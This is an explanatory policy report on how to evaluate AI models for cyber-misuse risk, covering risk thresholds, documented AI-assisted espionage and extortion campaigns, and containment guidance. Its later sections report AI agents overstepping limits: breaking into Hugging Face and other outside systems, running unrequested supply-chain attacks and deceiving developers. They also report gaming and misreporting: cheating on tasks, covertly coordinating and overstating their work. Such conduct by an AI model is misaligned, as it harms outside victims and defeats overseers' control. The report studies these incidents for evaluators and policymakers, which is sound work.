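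The estimate depends on a specific test result, which is the most useful feature of the approach. Halstead and Righetti imagine a study in which an AI model enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits while working alone and full-time for three months. They then ask how much harm would follow if anyone could download that model without safeguards.

To answer this, they made their own estimates and surveyed cybersecurity specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Under their risk model, expected damage from the first major worm would be about $1–10 billion a year higher. When they asked respondents about total risk without using the model, the median estimate of the chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled. The median estimate of expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of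 billions of dollars.

Those totals are high compared with the past. Even if losses were $10 billion a year after a fivefold rise, they would have been $2 billion a year before it, almost twice the ten-year average loss from the two worms of 2017. Respondents may have been thinking of something worse than NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of the 2017 attacks could have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry, for example, contained an accidental "kill switch" that halted it after seven hours. A 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion worm would add $1 billion to the expected yearly loss.

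### The most uncertain inputs

Respondents disagreed most about how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. Willingness is especially hard to settle with evidence. Individual hackers often released worms between 1998 and 2005, when security was poor. But people who did it for fun may not be a good guide to professional criminals, who want money and want to avoid a worldwide manhunt.

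The survey was also small. Its first wave had 13 superforecasters and 8 experts, and its second had 13 superforecasters and 4 experts. The researchers chose experts who were easy to reach. With only four experts, the median can change a lot if one of them changes their answer.

The model may underestimate the risk because it assumes that everyone in a class is equally capable, and so uses one probability for the whole class. In the imagined study, 25% of moderately skilled hackers succeed. If ten such hackers were willing to release a worm and each independently had a 25% chance of being able to, the chance that at least one could do it would be 94% (1 − 0.75¹⁰). If the model used 25% for the whole class, it would put that chance at only 25%. Halstead and Righetti concede that a separate input for the number of attackers might have been better.

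The risk model's estimate of added damage assumes no benefit to defenders, but an AI model that finds elite exploits could also help software makers find and fix the same flaws. The survey therefore asked about giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before an open release, and about keeping a model closed with safeguards. The median expert and superforecaster thought both would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

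The model also covers only worms that don't rewrite themselves after release. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* describes a laboratory prototype, confined to an isolated virtual environment, that uses a freely available AI model and doesn't depend on a single weakness. If such worms became practical, attackers might combine many ordinary flaws instead of using an elite exploit. The ability that GovAI treats as the bottleneck would then no longer limit them, and a test for it would give too little warning.

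The survey's median expert expected AI to reach the imagined test result in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Both forecasts predate Claude Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti now call these dates conservative and say it is difficult to rule out that an open version of a model at Mythos Preview's level would already qualify.

Finding out would take a large study. Forty hackers working for three months would put in ten person-years of labour, and a result of 25% would still have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Any exploit they produced would also be dangerous. Evaluators will therefore probably have to rely on what models can do alone.

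### Lines based on harm

With a perfect estimate of harm, a government or a company would still have to decide how much to accept. Some have therefore set a limit in deaths or dollars.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause over $100 billion in economic damage, according to Halstead and Righetti. A worm like NotPetya, at about $10 billion in damage, would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's.

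California's phrase "single incident" excludes much of mass cybercrime. If a model led to 2,000 more ransomware attacks at $600,000 each, they would cost $1.2 billion in total, but each attack would fall far below the threshold. An attack on a chain of hospitals could cross the threshold through deaths and injuries at a much lower financial cost.

A government can start with a limit on expected harm and work backwards to a capability limit. For example, it might decide that no model should add more than $500 million a year to the expected damage from worms. If a worm would cause $10 billion in damage, the model could raise the yearly chance of one by at most five percentage points. Experts would then have to say which test result implies an increase of that size. Murray and colleagues hope regulators will set limits in terms of expected harm, since people may find it easier to agree on an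 acceptable loss than on an acceptable benchmark score. That seems plausible, although people could end up disagreeing about the risk model instead. If the uncertainty is as large as in the ransomware scenario, a developer and a regulator could defend estimates on opposite sides of the limit.

### OpenAI's two levels

Most developers set capability thresholds instead, because they can test what a model can do before releasing it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for cybersecurity.

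OpenAI rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks that stop cyber operations from growing. One way is to carry out a whole attack automatically on a target with fairly good defences, which OpenAI calls "reasonably hardened". The other is to find flaws that would be useful in a real attack and exploit them, again automatically. The scenario is mainly that familiar attacks become far more numerous. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases such a model.

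A model is Critical if it meets either of two much harder conditions. The first is that it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The second is that, given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish. OpenAI fears that one attacker could use such a model to hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own, so it requires safeguards even during the model's development.

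The worm scenario shows that the levels don't closely match the amount of harm. An attacker needs an exploit for only one widely used product to release a worm that costs $10 billion. A model that could supply that exploit, but couldn't do the same for many hardened systems, might be rated High rather than Critical, so the High level can include some very large disasters.

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it called Astra its first Critical model.

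OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the designation, limiting the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A capability threshold of this sort determines which safeguards a company applies but doesn't by itself forbid a release, and the remaining risk depends on how well those safeguards work.

Outside tests give the designation some support. Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy range looks a lot like attacking a hardened target when given only a goal. But nobody was defending that network, and Irregular's finding about "fully hardened" targets is evidence against the designation. An evaluator could reasonably argue that the model had not quite reached Critical. OpenAI's decision to apply the stricter level anyway makes sense, because underestimating the model would be much worse than overestimating it.

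### What companies share and governments have published

The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 review found some common ground among companies. The five abilities it lists, from planning an attack to completing one against a hardened target, overlap with OpenAI's levels on zero-days and whole attacks. The Forum compares a model with other available resources, so its approach tracks marginal risk more directly than OpenAI's. But "significantly" better is as vague in the review as in the European Code.

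No government appears to have published a capability threshold for cyber misuse. The American threshold is classified, and the European ones are still to come. NIST's draft explains how to estimate risk but doesn't set a limit on how much is acceptable. California's threshold is public, but it describes a disaster rather than a model capability, so a developer still has to judge whether its model could contribute to one.

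### Thresholds stated as probabilities

Jackson, Raman and colleagues, who criticised companies' thresholds for their weak connection to specific threats, propose estimating risk with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. An evaluator can enter a test result, an incident report or an expert's opinion at the relevant point, and the network updates the estimate of risk. Their example is AI-assisted phishing. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks.

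An invented case shows how the updating works. Before testing, an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would greatly help ransomware gangs. The model then passes a range test that 90% of truly dangerous models would pass, along with 30% of the others. The chance that it is dangerous rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

If gangs then turn out to be using the model in a way that is three times as likely when a model is dangerous as when it isn't, the chance that the model is dangerous rises to 69%. With a threshold of 50%, the test result alone wouldn't trigger new safeguards, but the test result and the evidence of gang use together would.

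This handles doubt better than a simple pass mark. OpenAI's statement in August that it could not rule out the Critical level implied a probability without giving it. A company that had to state that probability in advance would find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. But the method needs honest starting figures, because a developer that chose its own could choose the outcome. If the evaluator had begun at 5% instead of 20%, the same evidence would have led to 32%, and the model would have stayed below the line.

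The evidence also has to be independent. Two tests that use similar tasks may have the same flaw, and counting both in full would make the evaluator too confident.

### Which lines can a test check?

| Line | What a test can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High level | Whether a model completes attacks on cyber ranges or exploits flaws in real software | Whether the target is "reasonably hardened"; whether attackers could now do much more |
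| OpenAI's Critical level | Whether zero-day exploits work; whether a model completes a range with no planted route | How many systems are "many"; what makes an attack new |
| The Frontier Model Forum's five abilities | How a model scores against other models and tools | How much better is "significantly" better |
| The imagined result of Halstead and Righetti | What share of hackers develop an elite exploit | Who counts as moderately skilled; how many would release a worm |
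| California's SB 53 | Nothing directly | Whether the model could contribute to a disaster of that size |
| A probability threshold | Some of the evidence that goes into the estimate | The starting figure and the strength of each piece of evidence |

The thresholds that are easiest to test are the least directly tied to harm. Evaluators can rerun a cyber range on a new model within days and get a clear count of successes, but they can infer little from that count about how many hospitals or factories will suffer. They can't run a comparable test for a threshold such as a $1 billion disaster.

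Clearer definitions could narrow several of the judgements in the table. OpenAI could list the systems it considers hardened and say how many a model must defeat. AISI or its American counterpart could define a standard defended network, with named security products and a set response time. Developers and government testers would then be judging models against the same target, even if they disagreed about the results, though neither change would settle how much damage society should tolerate.

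## Which of the scenarios have happened?

Attackers have used AI models in at least five of the seven scenarios: mass cybercrime, intrusion into company networks, espionage, the search for zero-days and the deception of staff. Disruption of critical infrastructure is a borderline case. None of the main disclosures of 2025 and 2026 describes a worm that a model helped to write. In 2026, models also broke into real organisations during tests, although nobody had told them to attack those targets.

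### A spying campaign run mostly by a model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into "a handful" of them.

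Human operators chose the targets. The model gathered information, found weaknesses, wrote exploits, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators stepped in mainly to approve the start of an attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

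This campaign confirms the espionage scenario, and Claude's contribution was mostly automation. The group relied on ordinary open-source tools, and a state could have run the same campaign with more staff. Automating 80–90% of the work could allow five to ten times as many attempts, but the gain here was probably smaller because the operators had to check Claude's findings. Claude often overstated them and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries.

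The campaign also suggests that spies may not need a very reliable model. GTG-1002 failed to breach most of its targets and was caught, but it gained access to some valuable ones. Some states may be more willing to risk failure when each attempt takes few resources.

Outside security researchers doubted parts of the account when it appeared. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. Some also questioned the 80–90% figure. Anthropic bases it partly on the pace of requests, which reached several operations per second. This pace is good evidence that software was driving the model, but weaker evidence of the model's share of the whole effort, because Anthropic can't see what the operators did elsewhere.

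### Criminals who used Claude

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published in August 2025, describes several criminal cases. In the most serious, an attacker used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included health-care providers, emergency services and government bodies, and the demands ranged from about $75,000 to more than $500,000, according to Particle News' *Anthropic details AI-driven extortion spree as it tightens safeguards on Claude*.

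The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported that Claude chose which data to steal and set the ransom demands. This case resembles the scenario of the gang and the hospital, and the model did work that evaluators find hard to test.

Another criminal, who had only basic coding skills, used Claude to build ransomware and sell it. This is an example of what NIST calls accessibility, though a sale doesn't prove that any buyer used the ransomware successfully. North Korean workers also used Claude to fraudulently get remote jobs at American technology companies, a form of staff deception that the official documents don't mention.

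The company's next large set of cases, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026.

| Attacker | Recorded harm | Closest scenario | What the model added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group | Attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe; theft of mail records from at least eight | Espionage; deception of staff | Ran most stages, from fake messages to sorting stolen data |
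| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators | Attacks on about 50 organisations; theft of student data and citizens' records | Espionage; zero-days | Searched for unknown flaws around the clock |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Theft of over a terabyte from one technology provider, and of data belonging to about 200 customers of another firm | Mass cybercrime | Made sense of unfamiliar systems within hours |
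| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Theft of 26 gigabytes from one victim, with demands of $1.5–2.5 million | Mass cybercrime | Helped repeat one attack against about 30 AI companies in four days |
| GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist | Takeover of at least four websites; theft of about 140,000 records, some listing people's political opinions | Intrusion; zero-days | Helped write an exploit for an undocumented flaw |

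The Russian case has the most outside support. Anthropic's attribution matches public reports that connect the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds operation. In July 2026, Microsoft also published its own account of one of the group's methods. This supports the claim that the thefts happened, but only Anthropic could observe how much Claude contributed.

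GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products detected its spying software, and rebuild the software until it went undetected. A year earlier, Britain's NCSC had warned that groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using language models to evade detection, according to The Independent's *China and Russia posing 'significant threat' to UK*. Models still do poorly on many evasion tests, but that matters less when an attacker can keep trying in private until a version works.

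It is less clear whether a state directed GTG-10007. The group collected the kind of foreign military and policy documents an intelligence service would want, but two of its operators were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive security. They used Claude to look for flaws in security products and network equipment, and in one month a single workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days. In their own laboratory, the operators confirmed several previously unknown flaws. If students can do this with a commercially available model, evaluators who associate zero-days mainly with states and rich criminals should consider a wider range of attackers.

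The theft from about 200 customers of one software firm was a supply-chain attack, a type of attack that none of the four official cyber passages names. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all the work in the theft.

None of these attackers used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, possibly because of safeguards and restricted access. They did all this with weaker models, so a government that tracks only the strongest models' test scores could miss much of the harm already happening.

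### How most banned accounts used the model

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader view, based on 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of them used Claude to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to spread through a network.

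Spreading through the network was the main bottleneck for the gang attacking the pump manufacturer. These figures suggest that few attackers were yet getting AI help with that step. But the figures end in March 2026, a month before a model first finished AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, and capable models may since have changed what attackers ask for.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score that combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample also includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it doesn't measure how common each kind of misuse is among all attackers.

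GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used about 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts did. It stood out because its software let the model chain those techniques together. Counting techniques alone would have made GTG-1002 look ordinary, which is a reason to test whole attacks as well as separate skills.

### Attacks on governments in autumn 2026

On 22 October 2026 the European Commission detected an intrusion into its systems. A spokesperson later confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026). Politico identified the tool as ARTEX, Chinese security-testing software that can direct several AI agents and work with different language models. The FBI said various attackers had used ARTEX around the world since at least August.

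The Commission took several applications offline. Associated Press' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) reported that the Commission later found the attackers had taken names and email addresses from EU Academy, a training website. The Commission did not say how many people were affected or who was responsible.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, detected an attack on 26 November and took services offline. *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reports that the department continued to pay pensions and benefits and found no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal data. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*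 (IBTimes UK, 2026) cautions that his statement is not a completed forensic finding, and the government has not identified the tools.

The NCSC's description of the wider pattern is more useful to evaluators than either case. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and gaining no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had expected this outcome, writing that the worst scenarios might consist of familiar attacks in greater numbers.

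Britain counts government among its critical sectors, so the attack on the benefits department could qualify as disruption of critical infrastructure. But the department switched off the services itself as a precaution, and the role of AI is unconfirmed. The more serious version is still a forecast by the NCSC, which considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028.

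### Attacks during tests

METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested joined the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to CSIS, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

OpenAI had a warning weeks before the attack, according to a timeline cited in Musheno's essay for CSIS. Models in training were accidentally given impossible tasks, and they used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat. OpenAI noticed only when this caused an outage. It fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used during the attack.

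Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its cyber evaluations. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. A malicious software package from one test also ended up on 15 outside systems.

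The two failures had different causes, though this made little difference to the victims. OpenAI's models broke out of their environment and attacked a company to cheat. Anthropic's models had instructions to attack a target and wrong information about whether it was real, so most of the blame belongs to the people who set up the test.

In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. Google and Meta also reported escapes. An executive at the security company Mitiga wrote in TechRadar that four developers had disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. His own tally is over 80.

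These incidents are also evidence about misuse. If a model can break into a real company's systems without being told to, a criminal could probably do the same with that model if its safeguards failed, or with an equally capable open model.

### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI used information from such incidents to build simulations in which a model had a security task with a limited scope. It then recorded whether the model attacked anything outside that scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out a full, unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

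In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. All of this happened inside the simulation, but Astra still carried out a supply-chain attack and deceived developers, and governments have published no direct misuse test for either skill.

How far Astra disobeyed is open to argument. It often asked permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The two older models never asked. A person could read that reply as consent, so unclear instructions may explain part of the 29.2%. They can't explain all of it, because Astra still occasionally completed attacks on other systems after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI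 scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in some cases Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway.

The figure is a poor estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the OpenAI classifiers meant to block such behaviour and chose situations that resembled past failures. Astra may also have noticed that the environment was simulated. If it did, it might have attacked more freely because nothing was at stake, or behaved better because it suspected a test. AISI concludes only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

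OpenAI's own tests of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, raised related concerns. The company cancelled its October release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting accurately on its work.

### New rules for containing tests

The NCSC responded to the summer's incidents with interim advice on human oversight, isolation and stopping AI agents quickly, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The American guidance of 16 October is more detailed, with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. CAISSI developed it with the NSA and CISA, the US cyber defence agency, according to ExecutiveGov.

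The agencies introduced the term "SI control incident" for significant uninstructed actions that break an operator's rules or security measures. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cyber incident is one in which a computer system is the target. The guidance also covers near-misses. The coordination that OpenAI's models attempted before the Hugging Face attack would count as a near-miss if the agencies judged that it had not already become an incident.

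The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* and Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describe what testers should now do:

- give agents only the access they need, and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows approved destinations only;
- search test environments for hidden communication between agents and for ways they could keep running unnoticed;
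- decide in advance when to shut a model down, including when the monitoring itself fails;
- preserve the model and its environment for investigators;
- restart only after checking that the containment works and senior leaders have accepted the risk;
- report incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA, and tell the public as early as feasible.

The agencies also warn against relying only on other AI systems to watch the model, but Chris Painter of METR told Congress that developers depend almost entirely on AI monitors because the records are too long for people to read. Human reviewers could check a sample of the records, or only the actions that a monitor flags, but if they checked only flagged actions, they would miss whatever the monitor missed.

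CISA says the practices are meant particularly for unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Government evaluators often test such models, so the advice applies to them as much as to developers. It also makes some tests harder to run. Evaluators can't use a sealed network to see how a model would approach a company over the open internet, and checking the containment takes time that an American evaluator with a 30-day limit may not have. Musheno accepts these drawbacks, arguing that after the recent failures, evaluators should not try to reproduce real conditions perfectly.

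The guidance helps the victims less. As the Mitiga executive points out, none of the organisations that the escaped models reached was training or evaluating an AI agent at the time. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the delays he cites support his argument, because an organisation can't search for an intruder it doesn't know about. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

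### Why cases go unrecorded

Most of the detailed evidence on misuse comes from Anthropic, which acknowledges that it sees only how people use Claude. If an attacker plans an operation with one developer's model and carries it out with another's, each developer sees only part of the operation. No developer sees what people do with downloaded open-weight models.

Attackers also hide behind other people's accounts. GTG-50029 worked for a month using only stolen access keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Its activity appeared to come from the legitimate customers, who also paid for it.

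Anthropic's incentives could lead it to overstate or understate the threat in its reports. It sells AI to defenders and uses the reports to recommend AI to them, so it benefits if readers take the threat seriously. But it has little reason to publicise attacks that its safeguards missed, and it can't report attacks it never discovered.

Victims have reasons to stay quiet about attacks, and some never learn they were attacked. Suppose each AI-assisted spying operation has a 10% chance of becoming public within a year (an invented figure). The chance that none of ten operations became public in that time would then be 35% (0.9¹⁰). A worm that disabled thousands of companies would be impossible to hide, so the lack of any report of one is better evidence that none has happened. But investigators who found such a worm might never learn whether a model had helped write it.

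## Which scenarios should be tested first?

Evaluators have limited staff and time, so they have to test some scenarios before others. Most recorded misuse is crime or spying, so evaluators who went by the record would start with those. But the record can't include attacks that only a future model will make practical.

Experts disagree about several choices, and an evaluator can decide one without deciding the others. For example, an evaluator who worries most about rare disasters might still choose to test either open or closed models first.

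Many organisations stated their positions in comments on NIST's draft guidelines on misuse. Those that commented in September 2024 discussed misuse in general, because NIST had not yet added the cyber appendix. Their arguments apply to hacking but were not written to rank kinds of cyberattack.

### Common crimes or rare disasters

Ransomware attacks happen every day, so evaluators can estimate what they cost now and check later whether a new model made them worse. Lukošiūtė and Swanda advise assessing likely adoption before building a test, which favours testing common crimes first because there is more evidence about them. The NCSC's report that AI-assisted attackers in autumn 2026 were mostly exploiting old weaknesses faster and more cheaply also favours starting with common crimes.

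The case for testing disaster scenarios first depends on how hard disasters are to recover from as well as how much they destroy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that specialists can restore ten firms a week. If criminals attack 200 firms over a year, about four need help each week and none has to wait. If a worm hits all 200 on one day, the average firm waits nine and a half weeks for help. At $50,000 per firm for each week offline, the waiting alone costs $95 million.

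In 2026 Halstead and Righetti chose worms for their detailed risk model, and Senators Cantwell and Rounds asked for standards that cover automated attacks on critical infrastructure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, wanted numerical limits on the worst outcomes. One example in MIRI's *Request for Comments on the AISI Draft Document* (2024) is that a developer would not release a model in a way that had more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to over 1,000 deaths. California's law counts only single incidents, but this limit counts all the deaths that follow from a release, so it would cover hundreds of hospital attacks that each killed a few patients.

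MIRI concedes that nobody has a good way to tell whether a model has crossed such a limit. For the most severe risks, it therefore wants developers to produce a safety case and independent reviewers to assess it. A safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

Estimates of rare disasters are also hard to check against events. If the yearly chance of a major worm is 2%, the chance of seeing none in ten years is 82%. If a model triples the yearly chance to 6%, the chance of seeing none is still 54%, so an evaluator who had badly underestimated the danger would probably go the whole decade without a worm to reveal the mistake.

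Commenters also disagree about how to use limits on harm. Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), five GovAI researchers writing in their own names, argue that risk estimates are too unreliable to be the direct basis for deciding whether a developer may release a model. They would use limits on harm mainly to set capability thresholds, because evaluators can measure capabilities more reliably than risk. The Center for AI Policy, in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), asks that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure the risk. MIRI doesn't want developers to set the limits alone.

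The two kinds of scenario can also overlap. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that automated attacks could overwhelm defenders' resources. Many small crimes would then leave victims waiting for help, just as a worm would. Evaluators who test for common crime should therefore find out how many attacks a model can run at once, as well as how much each one costs.

### Novices or skilled attackers

A model can increase the harm from cyberattacks by helping novices become attackers or by making existing gangs and states more dangerous. As an invented example, suppose a model encourages 10,000 novices to try, each with a 0.5% chance per year of one successful attack costing $200,000. They would cause about 50 attacks and $10 million in losses a year. If the model also let ten gangs each complete 20 more attacks a year at $500,000 each, the gangs would cause $100 million in extra losses. The novices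 would match them only if their success rate rose to 5%. Which scenario should be tested first therefore depends on how often novices succeed, which nobody has measured well with current AI agents.

The best argument for starting with novices is that coding agents solved challenges with almost no expert guidance in the RAND team's 2026 experiments. The best counterargument is that solving a challenge is only part of committing a crime, and a gang already has people who do the rest.

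There is also a large group of competent hackers, like those in Halstead and Righetti's worm scenario, who fall between novices and leading states in skill. They might add more risk than either group if a model removed the one obstacle in their way.

An evaluator concerned about novices should test the whole attack against an ordinary target, with the safeguards on. The individual tasks need not be very hard. For skilled attackers, the evaluator should test the stage that limits them, using a much harder task and probably with the safeguards off. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that skilled hackers may break into a developer's systems or get around a model's protections.

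A skilled attacker can also supply what a model lacks. MIRI warns that a model may fail to exploit one class of vulnerability but still exploit others, especially if the attacker gives it suitable documentation. A test without such documentation could accurately estimate a novice's chances but underestimate a gang's.

Better information about attackers would help evaluators choose between these groups, because a technical test can't show whether, for example, a teenager who could attack a hospital would want to. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, recommends in its comment *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that developers consult independent experts, including social scientists, when they write threat profiles. One of its examples is information about how people who might use a model for large-scale cyberattacks are likely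 to behave.

### Helping a person or attacking alone

Evaluators who want to test assistance first can cite how people use models now. Most of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied used Claude to develop tools such as malware, and few used it to move through a network. Musheno proposes comparing people with and without a model, which would measure this kind of help. A gang may get such help even from a model that can't complete an attack.

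Other experts give more weight to where the technology is heading. Schuett and colleagues asked NIST to cover AI agents in its advice on monitoring models after release. They noted that agents can change their surroundings and interact with each other, so a model's text output may not reveal misuse. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) also asks for attention to multi-agent systems, where misuse can spread from one agent to the next.

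In its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), a response to the second draft, the think tank Institute for Security and Technology said NIST should add agents to its list of challenges. The institute expected agents to make it less clear who is liable for harm, because they weaken the link between what a person intended and what eventually happens. For example, a gang member who gives an agent a vague goal may not know which companies it will attack.

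It makes sense to test models alone first, and evaluators could run this automated test on every model. If a model completes an attack by itself under realistic conditions, they don't need a long human trial to show that it could help someone who has access to it. A model that fails might still help a person, so they could save human trials for those models and for questions the automated test doesn't cover, such as whether novices get past the safeguards.

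How quickly a test produces results also matters. Within months, newer agents had overtaken the chatbots used in RAND's trial, so a government that relied on human trials alone would often get results for a model after developers had replaced it.

### Hacking software or deceiving people

Public tests cover exploits much better than deception, probably in large part because exploits are easier to score. But ease of scoring is a poor guide to what attackers do. In their model of ransomware against small firms, Murray and colleagues estimate that 29% of gangs get in by exploiting a flaw. If that is about right, a test of exploits misses the other 71%, which may get in through deception, stolen passwords or some other route.

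A better argument for testing exploits first is that working exploits are much scarcer than convincing messages. Many models can already write a convincing message, so a new model that writes slightly better ones may add little risk. The argument is weaker for models that can imitate a colleague's voice or keep up a false identity for weeks, because older tools did these things less well.

One proposal from industry could make the imbalance worse. The Software & Information Industry Association's (SIIA) *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) recommends labelling a practice "aspirational" if no technical guidance exists for it. This would keep NIST from demanding what nobody knows how to do, and SIIA reasonably worries that lawmakers will turn voluntary advice into legal duties. But tests of deception have less guidance than tests of exploits, so a developer could treat deception tests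 as optional for that reason alone.

Who takes part in a deception test also matters. CDT and Data & Society, a research institute, commented on the first draft in 2024. Their comment, *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, notes that different types of phishing disproportionately target people of different ages. Suppose a fake invoice fools 5% of one age group and 20% of another. A trial that recruited mainly from the first group would measure a success rate near 5%, but an attacker could target the second.

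CDT and Data & Society suggested that social psychologists and behavioural economists help assess models' potential for deception. These experts could also help evaluators test whether a safeguard works. For example, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that a visible mark on an AI-generated video of a person could make it less useful for deceiving staff. An experiment could compare how many people the video fools with and without the mark.

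### Attacks that nobody ordered

NIST's drafts cover only misuse, and several commenters accepted that limit. In its 2025 comment, CDT agreed that one document can't cover every risk, but stressed that developers should still address the risks it leaves out. The Center for AI Policy wanted NIST to write a companion document on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) and loss of control. MIRI also looked forward to later guidance on these problems.

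In March 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology went further, asking NIST to treat an AI model as a possible insider threat. It described agents that drift from their intended task and perhaps collude with other agents to get around controls. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face.

The best argument for keeping misuse separate from attacks that models carry out uninstructed is that the two problems need different remedies. Banning a criminal's account doesn't stop a model that attacks without instructions. But some cases involve both problems. MIRI noted that malicious people may also use powerful models carelessly. If a gang tells an agent to attack a hospital and the agent then attacks the hospital's software supplier as well, the first attack is misuse and the second may be uninstructed.

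Evaluators can use the same simulated network to test a model's attack skill and whether it exceeds its permission. They would measure skill by telling the model to take over anything it can. In a separate set of runs, they would give it a task limited to one company and see whether it attacks a neighbouring company anyway. The runs need different instructions because a model with permission to attack everything can't exceed its permission.

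Answering the second question takes many more runs. An attacker needs only one success, so a model that finishes an attack in three of ten attempts is already worrying. Uninstructed attacks may be much rarer. If a model attacks without instruction in 1% of runs, evaluators who make ten runs have a 90% chance of never seeing it. They need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the $85 AISI paid for a long attempt with Claude Opus 4.6, 300 runs would cost about $25,500, and people would also have to check the records.

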